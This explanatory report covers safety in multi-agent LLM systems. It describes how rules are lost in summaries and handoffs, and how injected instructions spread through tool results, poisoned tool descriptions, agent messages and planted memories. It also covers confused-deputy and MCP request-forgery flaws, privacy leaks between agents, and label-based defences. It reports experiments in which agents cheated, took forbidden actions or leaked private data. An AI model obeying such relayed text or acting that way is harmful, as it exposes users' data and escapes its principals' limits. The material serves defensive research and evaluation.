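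Differences between models complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted far more often when the researchers set a low limit on context length, so the later rows probably contain more runs by models that omit more rules. The experiment also doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before their first compaction.

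The document-editing test fits the original figure much better. Keeping 75% of a document's content after 20 interactions means keeping about 98.6% per interaction. A constant rate fits the translation experiments badly. In the most complex chain, which passed through four other languages in each round, only about 5% of the original claims were still correct after ten rounds, but 4% still were after a hundred. The formula is a useful warning that small losses accumulate, but using it requires a measured rate for each kind of information, and it can't predict a long chain from a single step.

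*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) identified one reason losses accumulate. Six models played small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and passed the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain of eight had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

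In the games where the loss was largest, most of it came from writing summaries of summaries. When each writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, so the length limit was not the main cause. The change of agent did not cause the loss either, since a chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent.

### What helps

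Asking a model to keep the conditions is not enough. Salle and colleagues used a summary prompt that already included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically to preserve restrictions, but with it the model still kept fewer than 40% of them in many-turn conversations.

Structured fields work better. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs and inserted four fields: a stop label, the unmet requirement, the person who can approve it, and a safe alternative. Over two runs of each handoff, the share of runs with a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. With the other three fields but no stop label, the receiver still took a forbidden action in 7% of runs. In a related test, adding only the unmet requirement left the rate at 73.4%, so naming the problem without an instruction to stop may do little.

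Someone has to fill in the fields correctly, and in this test the researchers did it themselves. Wang and colleagues automated a simpler version. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any restrictions into a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. The list kept over 90% of the restrictions, and compliance on test questions with two possible answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

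Liu's results seem to contradict this, because telling the writers to keep a structured ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points changed little. This is probably because a field can preserve a rule that somebody has already stated, but Liu's agents were still working out the rules of the game and had nothing definite to enter.

Access to the original helps more with unfinished work, as the notes written from the full record show. For a known rule, the software can pass on just the original wording. Chen's software put each rule back into the context word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell from 30% to zero, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The method can't protect an understanding that nobody put into words.

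Storing the original where an agent can access it may not be enough. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores didn't improve, though the researchers did not report whether the file helped agents follow the rules. Passing the whole original to every component takes up context space and can conflict with confidentiality.

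Receivers can also check for authorisation before they act. Sun and colleagues told the receiver to do this and left the damaged handoffs unchanged. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and to zero with a stricter instruction. Another agent that received the same handoffs without the instruction would face the same risk. Reminders from the user helped less in the inbox experiment, where repeating the restriction after compaction cut sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100.

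This kind of check works when the receiver can identify which actions need approval. The planner could ask the manager before sending any file outside the company, whatever its memory contains. But the colleague in marketing works for the same company, so if the note about sales figures has been lost, the planner has no particular reason to ask about them.

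## How do hostile instructions travel from one component to the next?

A hostile instruction can spread through an agent system when one component restates it and the next treats the restatement as if it originated with that component. The same rewriting that accidentally drops a manager's conditions can also remove the signs that a text came from outside the system.

Suppose a stranger's email to the manager claims that finance has released the sales figures. The mail reader passes the text on, and the memory condenses the day's mail into notes, including "Finance has released the sales figures." On Wednesday the planner finds this note beside others that record the manager's own orders. It sends the figures to marketing and tells the booking agent that they are public. The booking agent never sees the email, and it has good reason to trust the message because it has checked the mail assistant's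 credentials.

The stranger only had to get one piece of text to the mail reader, and needed no access to the memory, the planner or the booking agent. The text also became harder to spot on the way. A filter that looks for commands in incoming mail might catch an order to forward a file, but the booking agent receives a short statement of fact in the assistant's usual style.

### The confused deputy

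Security engineers have known about this kind of problem since at least 1988, when Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy". His example was a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records, because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose where to save their debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the request indicated whose authority it was using.

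*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents. A component with few privileges retrieves a text and forwards a summary to a component with more privileges, which then misuses its legitimate authority. In the mail assistant, the planner is the deputy. It is authorised to send mail on the manager's behalf, and a stranger's claim leads it to do so.

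Hardy proposed that the user hand over a permission with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where the user could. A sentence in a language model's context comes with no such permission.

An attacker can trick a component into misusing its permissions (a "confused deputy" attack) without any language model making a mistake. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that the company Manifold Security published in July 2026. The assistant waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's mail, documents and calendar.

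### Four ways in

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than thirty attack techniques against agents, including attacks on the protocols that connect them. For the component receiving a text, these attacks differ mainly in who could have written the text and when the model reads it.

| Entry point | Who can put text there | When the model reads it |
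|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Anyone whose text the tool fetches | After the call |
| Tool description | Whoever runs or alters the tool's server | Before any call |
| Message from another agent | That agent, and anyone who has influenced it | On arrival, as a task or an answer |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the memory has taken in | Whenever a later search finds the note |

Tool results are an effective route for hostile instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system built to resemble those in commercial use. Injection through tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts.

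Tool descriptions reach the model before it calls any tool, so a hostile description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool it describes. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

Messages from other agents arrive with a claim about who sent them. Han (2026) points out in *The Envelope Layer* that A2A does not cryptographically tie the sender's credentials to the text the model reads. Han also cites A2ABreak, a security analysis that found 11 defects in the A2A protocol itself. One is that the original sender's identity is lost when an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which then delegates it again.

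Many developers therefore warn the agent in its instructions that messages from other agents are untrusted. Han tested such warnings in 1,200 trials. In each, another agent asked the receiver over A2A to install a program that would send out sensitive files. With a strongly worded warning, the share of trials in which the model failed to refuse fell by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weak warning achieved a quarter to half of that reduction. The attacker could reduce the strong warning's benefit by adding one line that made the message appear to come from the local user. This fits the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who wrote a text largely by how it sounds.

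Stored memory had a larger effect than any warning. In 320 further trials, Han varied only whether the agent's memory recorded past tasks as successes or failures. Records of success made the model more likely to comply with the malicious request, and records of failure made it less likely. When the memory held both, the model mostly behaved as if it had no memory.

Those records contained nothing hostile, but an attacker can plant hostile ones. Han describes MINJA, an attack in which a user with no special access writes harmful reasoning into an agent's memory just by asking it questions. Another attack, MemoryGraft, plants false records of successful tasks, because agents tend to repeat what has worked before. Memory also delays the effect of an attack. The email may arrive on Monday and change a decision weeks later, when nobody connects the two.

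### Instructions that spread

In 2024, *Prompt Infection* by Lee and Tiwari described an injected prompt that copies itself from one agent to the next. In 2026, The Hacker News reported in *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL had shown that hostile text can also spread through the files of standing instructions that agents keep between sessions and reread. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero.

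That is a much better result than Han's warnings achieved, but the two studies used different attacks, and a warning that stops one text may not stop another. Ferrag and colleagues cite 2025 work in which attackers who adapted their text to the defence got past it in at least half their attempts.

Nandy's system also had written rules in each agent's instructions, and 67% of its agents could still be made to act outside their role in at least one way. Nandy then added four defences around the models and measured each against the attack it addressed:

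| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning of inputs and outputs at each agent's boundary | Injection through tool results fell by 78% |
| Tools restricted to each agent's role | No agent gained privileges it should not have |
| Detection of unusual traffic between agents | Caught 84% of attempts to spread through the coordinating agent |

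Together they reduced the success rate of all attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 4.2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.958^20, or about 58%. Repeated attempts with the same text are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower.

### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

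Most tests count an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted. In September 2026, Safin and colleagues split this measure into two questions: whether the attack defeated the component it targeted, and whether anything harmful then happened.

The experiment used a pipeline of four agents. A Supervisor, which uses no language model, passes each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator decides whether to approve the task, and an Executor carries it out on a database of headers from 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. The Researcher and the Validator both ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters. There were 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe. Each was run with three random seeds, giving 180 trials for each combination of attack and defence.

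The defence, called an authorisation boundary, sits in front of the Executor and has two parts. The first is a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. The second is a policy oracle, an ordinary program that looks up whether a written policy permits the requested action. The Executor acts only if both checks succeed.

The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the Validator's genuine review was skipped or defeated. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

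In one attack, which the researchers call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval in the memory all four agents share. In the other, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that someone had already approved the task. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary without learning where it came from.

| Attack | Authorisation boundary | Unsafe tasks carried out | Validator's review bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
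|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Memory poisoning reached execution every time without the boundary. Adding the boundary kept every unsafe task from executing, even though the Validator was just as compromised. The 100% bypass rate follows from the experiment's design, because the forging routine never called a model. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a reviewer is compromised, but does not estimate how often poisoned memory would mislead a working reviewer.

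Safin and colleagues then tested the two parts of the boundary separately, against an attacker who had the secret key for signing tokens. The token alone was no better than no defence, because the attacker could sign a valid one. The policy oracle alone stopped everything that the full boundary had stopped. In their words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission." Against an attacker without the key, a token should prevent forged approvals and the reuse of old ones, but they did not test this. Whether the attacker has the key may also explain why signing helped so much in Nandy's system and not at all here. The separate tests used a single seed.

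The false approval in the planted document was so conspicuous that the Validator treated it as suspicious and never approved an unsafe task, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones. The rejection rate was lower with the boundary on, but the boundary can't have caused this, since it can only refuse tasks that the Validator has already approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the model's judgement.

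Adding an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator recovered most of the lost work. The Observer is one more call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that someone has already reviewed or approved the task. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4% (from 53 to 8 of 108 trials), while the bypass rate rose from zero to 4.2% (3 of 72 trials). Without the obvious forgery, the Validator had to judge the tasks on their merits and made a few mistakes, which the boundary stopped.

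The Observer looked for exactly the kind of claim the researchers had planted, and they warn against expecting it to do as well against an attacker who adapts. The false claim in the stranger's email to the manager is a plausible piece of office news, so a Validator would have less reason to suspect it and an Observer less reason to remove it.

### A flaw in five MCP servers

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin wrote that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. They were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang (Stanciuc, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, 2026).

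The flaw is server-side request forgery. An MCP server accepts a web address, or part of one, from an agent and sends a request there without checking where the address leads. If the server can reach internal systems that outsiders can't, whoever steers the agent can reach them through the server, which makes the server a confused deputy too.

NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, confirms the Google case. The flaw was in a Google toolbox that connects agents to databases. The toolbox cleaned up the parameters it received, but it followed any redirect, which forwards a request to another address, and did not check the network address of the final target. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and its rating lists no known attacks or public attack code. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and Google's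 advisory credits Mohiuddin.

For the other four organisations, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's own account. Mohiuddin wrote that JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched from any address. He also says five servers run by US federal agencies have unresolved findings.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams sharing no code would all make the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the mistake is. Measuring that would also require a count of the servers he examined that didn't have it.

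The press has gone further. The headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, says that AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through trusted MCP connections. NIST's record does not support this. It lists "a malicious data-driven prompt" as one possible trigger, meaning that text the agent reads could cause the server to make a bad request, but it does not describe one agent passing the instruction to another. The five servers had the same flaw because each team left out the same check.

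In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Mohiuddin, writing as Syed (2026), describes how hostile instructions can spread through what he calls protocol pivoting. An injected instruction causes an agent to call a tool over MCP. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust and then deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, describes three such scenarios, including one in which an attacker poses as an agent in A2A to gain abilities in MCP.

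The route is plausible because each protocol checks its own connection and neither records where an instruction began. But Mohiuddin's document is the kind of draft that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. It leaves protocol pivoting "for further analysis" and was due to expire on 3 December 2026. The laboratory studies are better evidence that instructions can spread between agents, and the Google flaw better shows what one misdirected request could reach.

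### Does authorisation outside the model contain the damage?

Safin and colleagues' result suggests that if a program outside the model checks every action, much of this may not matter, however many components an attacker fools. That program, the policy oracle, never reads the retrieved documents, so their wording cannot change its decisions, and it can stop an attack without recognising it. Nandy's restriction of tools by role worked on the same principle and eliminated one class of attack.

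It depends, however, on a policy that correctly distinguishes good actions from bad ones. In the main experiment, the oracle's policy was a copy of the researchers' own list of unsafe tasks, so the result shows that the Executor followed the list. They repeated the test with a policy that could be written without the list and that permitted each type of action only on certain resources. It also blocked every unsafe task. But this second policy agreed with the list on all 60 tasks, so the type of action and the resource were always enough to decide, whereas the manager's rule also depends on a message's content and the date.

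*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem more generally as a mismatch between trust and authorisation. A system normally gives an agent its permissions once, when the agent identifies itself. The agent's reliability then changes with what it reads, while its permissions stay fixed. The same permission to read mail lets an agent summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links.

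They support the argument with a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. In the proof, an agent simulates another program and takes the forbidden action only if that program finishes. A checker that could always predict the agent's behaviour could therefore predict whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The proof does not undermine a boundary like that of Safin and colleagues, which refuses a forbidden action when the agent requests it and so does not need to predict it. An action that the attacker wants and the policy permits is harder to stop.

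Shi and colleagues propose permissions that vary with trust. The system multiplies a trust score for the agent's information by a trust score for its plan, then divides by the risk of the action. If the result is high, the agent acts on its own. If it is moderate, the system asks the user, and if it is low, the system refuses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending the figures has a risk of 0.3 and the threshold is 1. If trust in both the information and the plan is 0.9, the ratio is 0.81 / 0.3 = 2.7, and the assistant sends them. If the information came from a stranger's email and its trust is only 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.27 / 0.3 = 0.9, and the system refuses. But the system can assign the lower trust only if it has a record that the note in memory came from a stranger, and Monday's summary omitted that fact.

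Software outside the model can also have flaws. The Google toolbox sanitised its inputs but then followed a redirect that bypassed the check. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's list of permitted sites protected one tool but not the one beside it. An authorisation boundary contains an attack only if every route to an action passes through it.

Even a complete boundary with the right policy does not prevent all damage. In the hijacking experiment, nothing unsafe happened, but a single planted claim stopped about half of the legitimate work. An agent can also give its user a false answer without taking any action that a policy would check. If the boundary stops the mail assistant from sending the figures on Wednesday, the note that finance has released them stays in the assistant's memory, where the planner will find it again on Thursday. The booking agent may already have a copy.

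## How does private information leak between components?

An agent system can leak private information between its components even when its answer to the user contains none of it. If the planner in the mail assistant sends the booking agent its whole conversation, including the sales figures, another department's agent then has those figures in its context, and perhaps in its memory, its logs and the requests it sends to the calendar server. The colleague in marketing may still get a reply with a time and no figures, so checking that reply would not reveal the leak.

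*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a similar case from healthcare. A scheduling agent returned a correct appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The paper lists seven channels through which data can leak: the final answer, messages between agents, the arguments an agent sends to tools, the results tools return, shared memory, system logs, and saved files. Most earlier benchmarks inspected only the final answer.

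### When is a flow of information improper?

Both agents in the mail example work for the same company, so it isn't obvious that the planner's message was a leak. One way to decide is to apply contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. In this theory, every social setting has norms about who may tell what to whom, and sharing information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

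*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each norm with five parameters. The table lists these parameters for the manager's rule and for the planner's message on Wednesday.

| Parameter | Manager's rule | Planner's message |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the information | The company | The company |
| Sender | The manager's assistant | The manager's assistant |
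| Recipient | The finance team | Another department's booking agent |
| Type of information | Quarterly sales figures | Quarterly sales figures |
| Condition on passing it on | In confidence until Friday | None |

The flow is improper because the message has the wrong recipient and lacks the condition. The same figures could properly go to the finance team on Wednesday. Nissenbaum's theory concerns information about people, so the example uses its method but not its moral claims. The theory also allows justified exceptions. For example, a doctor may have to report an infectious disease against the patient's wishes, because the report serves the purposes of healthcare.

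Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or data minimisation, the principle of sharing only what a task requires. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite her theory but measure data minimisation. They count sharing any unneeded field as a leak, even if the data never leaves the system, on the grounds that European, American and Quebec law all limit unnecessary sharing. They distinguish this from a breach, in which an unauthorised person gets the data. A high leakage rate in their results therefore means many opportunities for a breach. Some of the sharing they count as leakage might also be acceptable under a hospital's own norms.

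### Leakage in answers and in messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues gave five models 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical task came with 29 private fields, and two experts in the task's domain judged that it required only three of them. Each model did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair, in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. A run counted as leaking through a channel if any unneeded field appeared there. The table shows the results for pairs.

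| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages between agents leaked | Answer clean, but messages or memory leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

Single agents leaked private information in their final answers in 43.2% of runs, and pairs of agents did so less often. But pairs also leaked through their messages and, in 46.7% of runs, through shared memory. In 68.9% of their runs, pairs leaked through at least one of these three channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that auditing only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked.

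Half of the tasks included an attack, but this made little difference, as messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without one. In a smaller test of four popular agent toolkits, also without attacks, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the absence of attacks, but their own breakdown contradicts this. In a third set of tasks, chosen for testing defences, final answers leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%). Leak rates clearly depend on the tasks and the set-up, and so can which channels leak more. The better-supported finding is that a final answer without private information is poor evidence that the internal messages didn't leak any.

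To measure leaks through tool arguments and logs, El Yagoubi and colleagues used a sample of 100 tasks per model. The agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of these tasks. Logs leaked more often because they record the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent private data to tools in 74% of tasks and left it in the logs in 85%, so it sometimes considered a private detail and correctly withheld it from the tool, but anyone with access to the logs could still read it.

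### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace tasks in which several people share one agent system. The researchers labelled each item of information by whether it should affect the decision at hand and by who may see it. Other people who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 86.5% of those about the decision and 80.6% of those about access, so some of what the benchmark counts as a leak is open to dispute.

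Every task could be solved without revealing anything improper, and the agents had strict instructions to protect privacy. In systems with several agents, 80% to 100% of runs still failed because the agents passed along an item that should not have affected the decision, exposed an item to the wrong person, or failed to gather a fact they needed. This is a demanding standard, since a single error makes the whole run a failure.

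GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, leaked private information more often when it was connected to the task or looked relevant to it. The model passed on only 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that makes an employee unavailable at ten o'clock. It also passed on 42.9% of items that looked relevant but had no bearing on the decision. The mail assistant faces the same difficulty with the sales figures, which look relevant to a meeting about the quarter.

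In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a human resources employee asked an agent using GPT-6 Astra to write an update on a job candidate from material in Gmail and Google Docs. The agent included a record of the candidate's background check in the update to the hiring manager, who didn't need it. Agents may also fail to consider who is asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone asked another person's agent for that person's emails, and the agent revealed a social security number and a bank account number.

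Longer exchanges give agents more opportunities to leak private information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, with each agent holding one person's private details. When the conversation grew from one turn to six, leakage rose as much as threefold. Models that shared more of the information needed for the task also leaked more of the other details, and the researchers conclude that sharing and leaking are fundamentally linked in current systems.

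That conclusion rests on seven open-weight models, most of them small, and the link looks weaker in the results of Gupta and colleagues. Working as single agents, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gathered about 97% of the facts they needed, but Kimi-K2.5 also passed on 49.5% of the unsuitable items, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore leak less without being less useful, although none of the eight models came close to avoiding leaks.

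One agent's leak may also encourage others. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network of 2,533 agents, each with a private profile of an invented person. Agents were several times more likely to disclose private details after seeing another agent do so (the paper gives both 5.1 and 8 times). The discussion topic may explain part of this increase, since some forums had ten times the leakage of others. In a separate test, explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced leakage but left it above 37.8%.

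### Secrets in harmless pieces

Several harmless answers can together reveal a secret, so checking each message separately isn't enough. Suppose the mail assistant's company pays its sales staff a bonus pool of 1% of quarterly sales. The 1% rate is in the staff handbook, and the personnel agent gives it to anyone who asks. The budget agent tells team leaders that this quarter's pool is €40,000. A team leader in marketing can divide €40,000 by 0.01 and learn that sales were €4 million, even though neither agent mentioned the sales figure or needed to know it.

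People could learn a secret by combining separate remarks long before computers existed. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party says that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another man then tells the priest, "I was the first person to confess to you." A guest who hears both remarks knows who the murderer is. For Nissenbaum, the crucial question is whether the norms that govern the original pieces of information are sufficient for what someone can infer from them.

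*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this kind of leak between agents. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second has their purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart.

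The test used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the test measured whether the defending agents would answer them. The table shows how often the attacker failed to reach a sensitive conclusion and how often a questioner reached a harmless one.

| Defending model | Defence | Sensitive conclusion blocked | Harmless conclusion reached |
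|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Joint vote | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joint vote | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Step-by-step reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% |
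| GPT-5 | Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Joint vote | 88.0% | 66.3% |

When the agents used only step-by-step reasoning, 68.9% of questioners succeeded with Qwen3-32B and 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the conclusion was sensitive or harmless. The agents could not distinguish sensitive conclusions from harmless ones because each had access only to its own table. When they tried to infer the questioner's existing information and goal, they blocked most attacks but also refused more harmless requests.

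In the joint vote, the agents pooled their records of past questions and answers, and any one of them could block a reply. The agents still handled harmless requests at least as well as before. But sharing these records opens another internal channel. The defence also relies on a list of sensitive combinations, which a company would have to draw up in advance.

An agent can also reveal a secret across several web searches, even when nobody is questioning it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which make an agent alternate between a company's private documents and the web. The paper assumes that an observer, such as a search provider, sees only the web searches. In one example, the agent searched the web twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a company called Lee's Market. It found the answer, 15%, in the company's files, and the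 next question led it to search the web for something else that was 15%. An observer could guess from these searches that the growth figure was 15%.

With a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. A privacy warning reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less. Training the model only to complete tasks raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose to 51.8%. When the training also penalised leaks, the success rate was 58.1% and leakage fell to 6.5%. The model learned to leave company names and exact figures out of its searches.

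This is the best trade-off in any of these studies, though only for small models and one kind of task. The measured leakage also depends on how well the observer guesses. On 100 of the tasks, the original observer recovered private facts from the trained model's searches in 7.3% of runs. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the observer, the figure was 14.3%.

### Defences that pass on less

Developers often guard the final answer, but this does little to stop leaks through internal channels. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, filtering the final answer cut leakage in answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. Telling the agents to respect privacy cut leakage in answers to 19% but internal leakage only to 29%.

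Other defences limit what reaches the next component. Developers can send only the fields a task requires, put a filter between agents, or give each agent its own data and memory. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks found in tests of three of these defences. The tests used different tasks and metrics, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Leakage | Cost | Tested by |
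|---|---|---|---|
| Program that masks unneeded fields in messages and memory | 31.5% to 2.4% | Tasks completed: 78.6% to 73.9% | El Yagoubi and colleagues |
| Filter model that checks what a single agent gathers | 24.8% to about 6% | Needed facts kept: 97.0% to 77.9% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Separate data for each person's agent, with direct messages between agents | 36.8% to 19.0% | Tasks completed correctly: 71.9% to 53.4% | Gupta and colleagues |

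The masking program appears to have the smallest downside, but for each of its 120 tasks it had the experts' list of the fields that each channel could carry, which a real system would lack. Most of the failures occurred in tasks where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. In another 50 tasks, chosen to examine the conflict between privacy and this need, settings that banned all sharing of sensitive data reduced task completion to between 35% and 65%.

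Separating the data works largely because the agents share less information of every kind. Each agent sees only its own user's information and has to ask the others for the rest. On average, the agents gathered only 57% of the facts they needed, compared with 96% for a single agent with access to everything. The drop in accuracy varied a good deal between models. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 83.3% of tasks correct to 71.1%, and GPT-6 Astra went from 76.3% to 41.9%.

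Adding memory recovers some of the lost performance but moves leaks outside the messages. When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol's agents private memories and a shared memory, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. With the strictest privacy instructions, the share of unsuitable items in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, partly because they sent fewer messages, so a test of messages alone would have shown an improvement. But the share of restricted items that reached someone who should not see them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions.

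A serious objection to filters is that the good ones are usually language models themselves. An ordinary program can look for account numbers or diagnosis codes, but 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes. In their tests, pattern matching found only 18% of leaks. Adding a language model raised this to about 93%, with false alarms on about 5% of harmless passages.

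Someone can also mislead a filter model, because it has to read the message it is judging. If the assistant's memory contains the stranger's false claim that finance has released the figures, a filter that sees this note may reasonably let them through. Gupta and colleagues' tests involved only cooperative users and no planted instructions, so their results provide little evidence of how well filter models would withstand an attacker.

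For simple requests, developers can avoid asking a model to judge what to share. An ordinary program could build the request to the booking agent from three fields (the day, the length of the meeting and the names of the guests) and leave out the conversation. The request would then have no field for the figures. This works as long as the developer can predict what the booking agent will need and none of the fields accepts free text. It doesn't prevent leakage by combination, and it is of little use for open-ended work such as research, where nobody can list the necessary fields in advance. For such work, a filter needs to know who may read each item, which is one purpose of the labels in the next section.

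## Can labels that travel with the data keep it safe?

Labels can keep an agent from obeying a stranger's instructions or sending data to the wrong person if someone labels the data correctly and software outside the model checks the labels before each action. Agents under such checks complete fewer tasks on their own, though newer designs have recovered much of the loss. Labels cannot show whether a statement is true.

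This approach is called information-flow control. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model in which every piece of data has a security class, and a fixed ordering of the classes determines where the data may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recent defences for agents as extensions of this work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the version for agents. The system labels each item when it enters, labels everything derived from labelled items, and checks the labels before each tool call. The checker is an ordinary program, like the policy oracle described earlier.

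### How labels combine

An integrity label is usually either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label is often a list of permitted readers. Denning orders labels from permissive to strict, and data may move only towards stricter labels. When a system combines two items, the result gets the most permissive label that is at least as strict as both. This label is the join of the two, written ⊔. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*). For this purpose, a lattice is an ordering in which every pair of labels has a join.

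For integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people allowed to read every source may read the result.

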